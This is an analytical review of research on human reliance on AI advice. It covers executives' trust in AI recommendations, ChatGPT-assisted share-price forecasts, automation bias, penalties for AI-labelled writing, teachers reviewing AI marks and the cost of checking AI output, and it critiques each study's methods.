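*Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes* (Keding and Meissner, 2021) provides the best-known evidence that managers trust AI as a source. Keding and Meissner gave 150 senior executives a hypothetical decision about investing in research and development, with advice from either an AI system or people. The executives found the AI advice more trustworthy and responded to it more favourably. They also thought the decision was better when AI had contributed to it. Keding and Meissner attribute this to the executives' greater trust in the AI adviser and their belief that a process using AI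 was more structured.

Lack of skill does not explain this preference. An executive who cannot judge a research project would be expected to rely on any adviser, and has no obvious reason to rely more on an AI than on a person.

The word "overreliance" in the title is harder to justify, because the investment was imaginary and had no outcome to show how much trust the advice deserved. The executives were also judging a recommendation, which is a different task from reviewing a finished report for mistakes.

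In a related study reported by CIO Dive, a news site for technology executives, Meissner and Keding gave 140 senior US executives the same AI recommendation about a new technology, and the executives made different decisions about whether to invest and how much. National culture may be one reason for such differences. SUFE's *Why do managers across countries differ in their reliance on AI?* describes a study of 172 managers in seven countries, where those from "tighter" cultures, which have stricter social norms, were more likely to rely on AI advice. Skill at strategy could also vary between countries, but there is no clear reason why it should be lower where norms are strict.

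### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

Executives' trust in AI looks more harmful in the experiment described in *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025). Nearly 300 managers and executives looked at recent share prices for the chip-maker Nvidia, and each privately forecast the price a month ahead. The researchers then split them at random. According to Dataconomy (2025), half discussed the share in small groups, while the other half questioned ChatGPT and could not talk to their peers.

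The executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and confident, and their forecasts became less accurate. Those who talked to peers became more cautious, and their forecasts improved.

The result about accuracy is weak, because everyone was forecasting the same share. Suppose the price starts at 100, the ChatGPT group forecasts 105 on average and the discussion group forecasts 98. The discussion group will be closer if the price ends below 101.5, and the ChatGPT group if it ends above. A share whose price varies by 50 per cent a year (one standard deviation) varies by about 50/√12, or 14 per cent, in a month. If the price is as likely to rise as to fall, the ChatGPT group would be closer about 46 per cent of the time. Adding executives would not change those odds much. The researchers would need many shares and many months to show that ChatGPT makes forecasts worse.

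The rise in optimism and confidence is better evidence because it does not depend on what the price did later, but it may have little to do with trust in AI. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that executives deferred to ChatGPT as an authority, and that ChatGPT relied on past trends, which for Nvidia had been steeply upward. If the second explanation is right, a human analyst who made the same argument might have had the same effect. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could have given some executives ChatGPT's answers and said they came from an analyst.

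The discussion group also had colleagues who could object to a forecast or look doubtful, so some of the difference in confidence between the two groups may come from hearing other views. A third group whose members reconsidered their forecasts alone, without ChatGPT, would have shown how much of the difference this explains.

### Knowing about AI, or knowing the task

Managers might also misjudge AI work because they misunderstand AI, even if they know the task well. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested a version of this idea on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and in most rounds they could change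 their answer.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, combining knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. They expected people with no background to distrust AI, people with a little to rely on it too much, and people with a lot to fall in between. They call this a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, because a little knowledge can make people overconfident. The table shows their statistical model's predictions of how often people would change their answer after AI advice.

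| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience with AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The pattern is real but small, and the fall at the top is probably smaller than it looks. In the model, a combined score of *b* changes the logarithm of the odds of switching by

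1.289*b* − 1.547*b*².

With a starting point of 20 per cent, this gives 16 per cent only at a perfect score of 1, which nobody achieved. At 0.86, the highest score in the summary table, it gives about 19 per cent. The people who knew most about AI therefore relied on it about as much as those who knew least.

The location of the peak is also unclear. The formula gives a peak at a score of about 0.42, but three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so on that curve most people would rely on AI more as they learned more about it. In the simple averages, though, switching peaked near the average score of about 0.22. Where the peak lies determines whether a short course on AI would make a typical manager more or less cautious.

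Skill at the task mattered too. People who got none of five practice aircraft right changed their answer after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got all five right. This fits the skill account, but it does not show that less skilled people trusted AI too much, because they made more mistakes to begin with and so had more answers worth changing.

Horowitz and Kahn also found that, among people who had done badly in practice, the share of answer changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased. Knowing about AI may therefore help people use it well even on tasks they are poor at, which we would not expect if lack of skill were the explanation. However, the survey dates from 2022, and its questions about AI may capture little of what managers now learn from using a chatbot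 every day.

### Cadets who followed less bad advice

A follow-up study supports both explanations less strongly. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. After adjusting for other differences, they estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the comparison group.

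The cadets knew more about AI than the public and were better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right against the public's 52 per cent. But once the analysis accounted for whether someone was a cadet, neither their background in AI nor their practice score significantly predicted whether they would follow wrong advice.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may have taught the cadets to use AI systems carefully. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, but whether the adviser was a person or an AI system made little difference. A manager who behaved this way would be responding to a tool's record rather than to the fact that it is AI. However, the cadets took the test three years after the public did, and all of them came from one institution, so their training is only one possible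 cause.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This does not necessarily show strong distrust of AI because, judging by the number of trials, the figure includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

### Lower marks for writing labelled as AI

People give creative writing lower marks when they are told that AI wrote it. We would expect the opposite if managers trusted anything that came from AI.

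Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023), in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, first reported that disclosing the use of AI had no meaningful effect on how people rated a piece of writing. But by 2026 they had run 16 experiments with 27,491 people, and *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, published in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, reported that people rated the same text lower when they believed that AI had written it or helped to write it. Ratings fell by 6.2 per cent on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing*, so a story that would have scored 5.0 would score about 4.7.

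*People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes several attempts to remove the penalty. The researchers varied the stories' style and characters, gave the AI a human name, and had participants read articles about how capable AI is. None of this reliably reduced the penalty, nor did asking people to judge coherence and logic instead of artistic merit. Describing the AI as a human author's tool also made no difference, even when the stories were prize-winning work by people.

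Readers mainly objected that AI writing was less authentic. That objection makes sense for a poem but hardly applies to a budget, which may be why the managers who checked business documents for planted errors did about equally well whether the documents were labeled as AI or human work. Radiologists rated advice lower when it was labeled as AI in one experiment, but not in its follow-up. The effect of the label seems to depend on the kind of work, so lower ratings for AI-labeled stories are poor evidence of how a manager would judge an AI-labeled contract.

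Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, used one experiment to measure how people respond to both a text and its authorship label. They took 30 passages from *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells the same incident in many styles, and had GPT-4 write a version of each. For each pair, 556 people chose the passage that better matched the named style.

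| Labels | Choices that went to the AI passage |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Correct | 47.8% |
| Swapped, so that the AI passage appeared to be Queneau's | 61.5% |

Without labels, readers slightly preferred the AI text. With correct labels, it dropped 7.5 points, enough to eliminate its lead. The human label also named a famous author, Queneau, so part of the drop may reflect respect for him rather than dislike of AI.

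A manager could therefore overrate AI writing for its polish, mark it down for its origin, and end up with roughly the right mark by accident. Hiding the source would then make her marks less accurate. Her staff's marks would also depend on whether they admitted to using AI, because she would penalize only those who did.

What people say about AI writing may not match what they do with it. Abel, an economist at Bowdoin College, gave 654 people a short story labelled as human or AI work. They rated the AI-labelled story lower, but spent as long reading it and were willing to pay as much to finish it. This was true even of the 36 per cent who said they valued human writing more. A manager who speaks dismissively of AI drafts may still approve them.

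### Teachers who left a harsh mark standing

Trust in AI as a source can also make people underrate work, as it did when Greek teachers reviewed marks that supposedly came from an AI system. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 teachers a pupil's exercise with a mark of five out of ten and said that either a colleague or an AI system had given the mark. A checklist showed which of the five answers were right, so the teachers could easily work out the fair mark. For some teachers the fair mark was eight, so five was too harsh, and for others it was two, so five was too generous.

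The teachers then gave their own mark. The table shows how far they ended up, on average, from the fair one.

| Error in the suggested mark | From a colleague | From an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Three points too low | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Three points too high | 1.93 | 1.81 (difference not significant) |

After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or about 22 per cent, when the mark was too low. So teachers corrected unfairly harsh marks less when they believed the marks came from AI.

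Lack of skill cannot explain this. The teachers were marking work in their own subject, the checklist gave them the answers, and the label they saw was random. The AI label also had the most effect on groups that should have resisted it if lack of skill were the cause. The estimated effect was 0.44 points among teachers with a master's degree or doctorate and 0.49 among those confident with technology, but close to zero among those with only a bachelor's degree and those less confident with technology. The uncertainty ranges overlapped for some of these comparisons, so the differences between groups may be partly due to chance.

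In the experiment, pupils did the work and AI had supposedly marked it, so the results do not show that people overrate what AI produces. When the suggested mark was too generous, the error closest to the complaint about managers, the AI label made no significant difference. That estimate was too imprecise to rule out an increase of 0.3 points, although an analysis of all the teachers together did find that the label's effect depended on whether the suggested mark was too high or too low.

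It is unclear why harshness should matter. Goulas and colleagues suggest that a strict AI marker seems more competent, but they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below a human colleague's in both cases. The teachers deferred to the AI's harsh marks even though they did not seem keen on AI marking. Their willingness to let AI grade averaged −1.0 on a scale from −5 to 5.

Doctors have also failed to use their training to catch an AI system's mistakes. DHInsights, a health-technology publication, reports experiments in which an AI system classified patients by how sensitive they were to a treatment. Doctors kept believing the treatment worked in cases where the evidence they saw showed it did not, and they did no better than lay people had in an earlier study. Noticing the error may have depended more on keeping track of the results than on knowing medicine, which would explain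 why medical training didn't help.

### When checking costs more than it saves

A manager may also approve bad AI work without thinking highly of it, because checking takes time and someone else will suffer from the mistakes. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model this choice mathematically in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. In the model, an employee can do a task herself, give it to AI and accept the result, or give it to AI and check the result. She weighs what she gains from success and loses from failure against the effort involved. Her firm has more at stake in the result and gives less weight to her effort.

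In the example they use to illustrate the model, the AI gets 65 per cent of tasks right and the employee 75 per cent. Success is worth 8 units to her and 14 to the firm, and failure costs her 6 and the firm 12. Suppose doing the task takes 2.5 units of her effort and using AI takes none. If she checks with effort *s*, between 0 and 1, the chance that she catches an error is

1 − 1 / (1 + 2*αs*),

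where *α* is her skill at checking. The results are as follows, with an *α* of 1 in the last row.

| What she does | Chance of success | Value to her | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task herself | 75% | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| Accepts the AI's work unchecked | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Uses AI and checks the work | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

An employee who is good at checking AI output will use AI and check its work, which is best for everyone. One who is bad at checking will accept the work without checking it because she still prefers that to doing the task herself, even though it is the worst result for the firm.

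The AI is wrong 35 per cent of the time. Catching an error lets the employee redo the task, which is worth 14 × 0.75 − 2.5, or 8 units, to her. The first bit of effort therefore gains her 0.35 × 8 × 2*α*, or 5.6*α*, for each unit it costs, so she will check only if *α* is above about 0.18. If she had the firm's stakes in the result, the threshold would fall to about 0.08, and an employee with an *α* of 0.15 would start checking without having become more skilled.

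Nobody in this model overrates the AI's work. The employee knows that the AI is wrong about a third of the time and accepts its work anyway. Low skill still matters because it makes checking a poor use of her time, whereas the complaint says it makes bad work look good.

Huang and colleagues describe an employee using AI, but a manager who approves other people's reports may face a similar choice. If her bosses reward speed and clients don't find mistakes until a year later, she has little reason to read the reports closely. This would also explain why leaders in the Charter survey were more likely than workers to use AI output they doubted.

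People can check AI output less without trusting it more. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants put in less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction. Yet overall they gave its predictions too little weight, largely because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. A manager could likewise skim an AI report and still underrate it.

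Sharing blame is another possible incentive, though AI may be poorly suited to this. In an online sales-forecasting experiment with experienced managers, Aschauer, of the Bundeswehr University Munich, found that managers who could share responsibility with an adviser used advice partly to do so. They preferred to share it with people, whom they could blame, rather than with an algorithm, unless they thought the algorithm was socially competent. This may help explain why, in firms with AI agents on the organisation chart, managers took less responsibility for documents from an "AI employee" than for those from an AI tool.

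Researchers could separate the effect of incentives from overrating by asking managers, just before they approve a report, how likely it is to contain a serious error. If the true chance is 35 per cent, a manager who says 35 per cent and approves the report anyway has judged it correctly, while one who says 5 per cent has overrated it. Paying managers for each error they find should improve the first manager's checking more than the second's, because the second expects to find few errors.

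### Why executives and employees disagree about AI

Surveys that compare executives with their staff, such as Charter's, cannot separate these explanations. Executives would trust AI output more than their staff do if they had more faith in AI, knew less about the work or had less to lose from a mistake.

Survey questions about the benefits of AI are also hard to interpret because executives and employees do not receive the same benefits. Suppose AI saves a director three hours a week by summarising reports, while each of her analysts spends an extra hour correcting the summaries. If a survey asks whether AI saves them time, the director will correctly say yes and the analysts will correctly say no. The survey would show a wide gap in enthusiasm even though nobody had misjudged the quality of the summaries.

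The director would be wrong if she assumed that her analysts were saving three hours too. To check whether she makes this mistake, researchers would have to survey her about their time as well as her own and compare her answer with a record of their hours. This would measure whether she overestimates what AI does for the firm, but she could do that and still correctly judge every AI report she reads.
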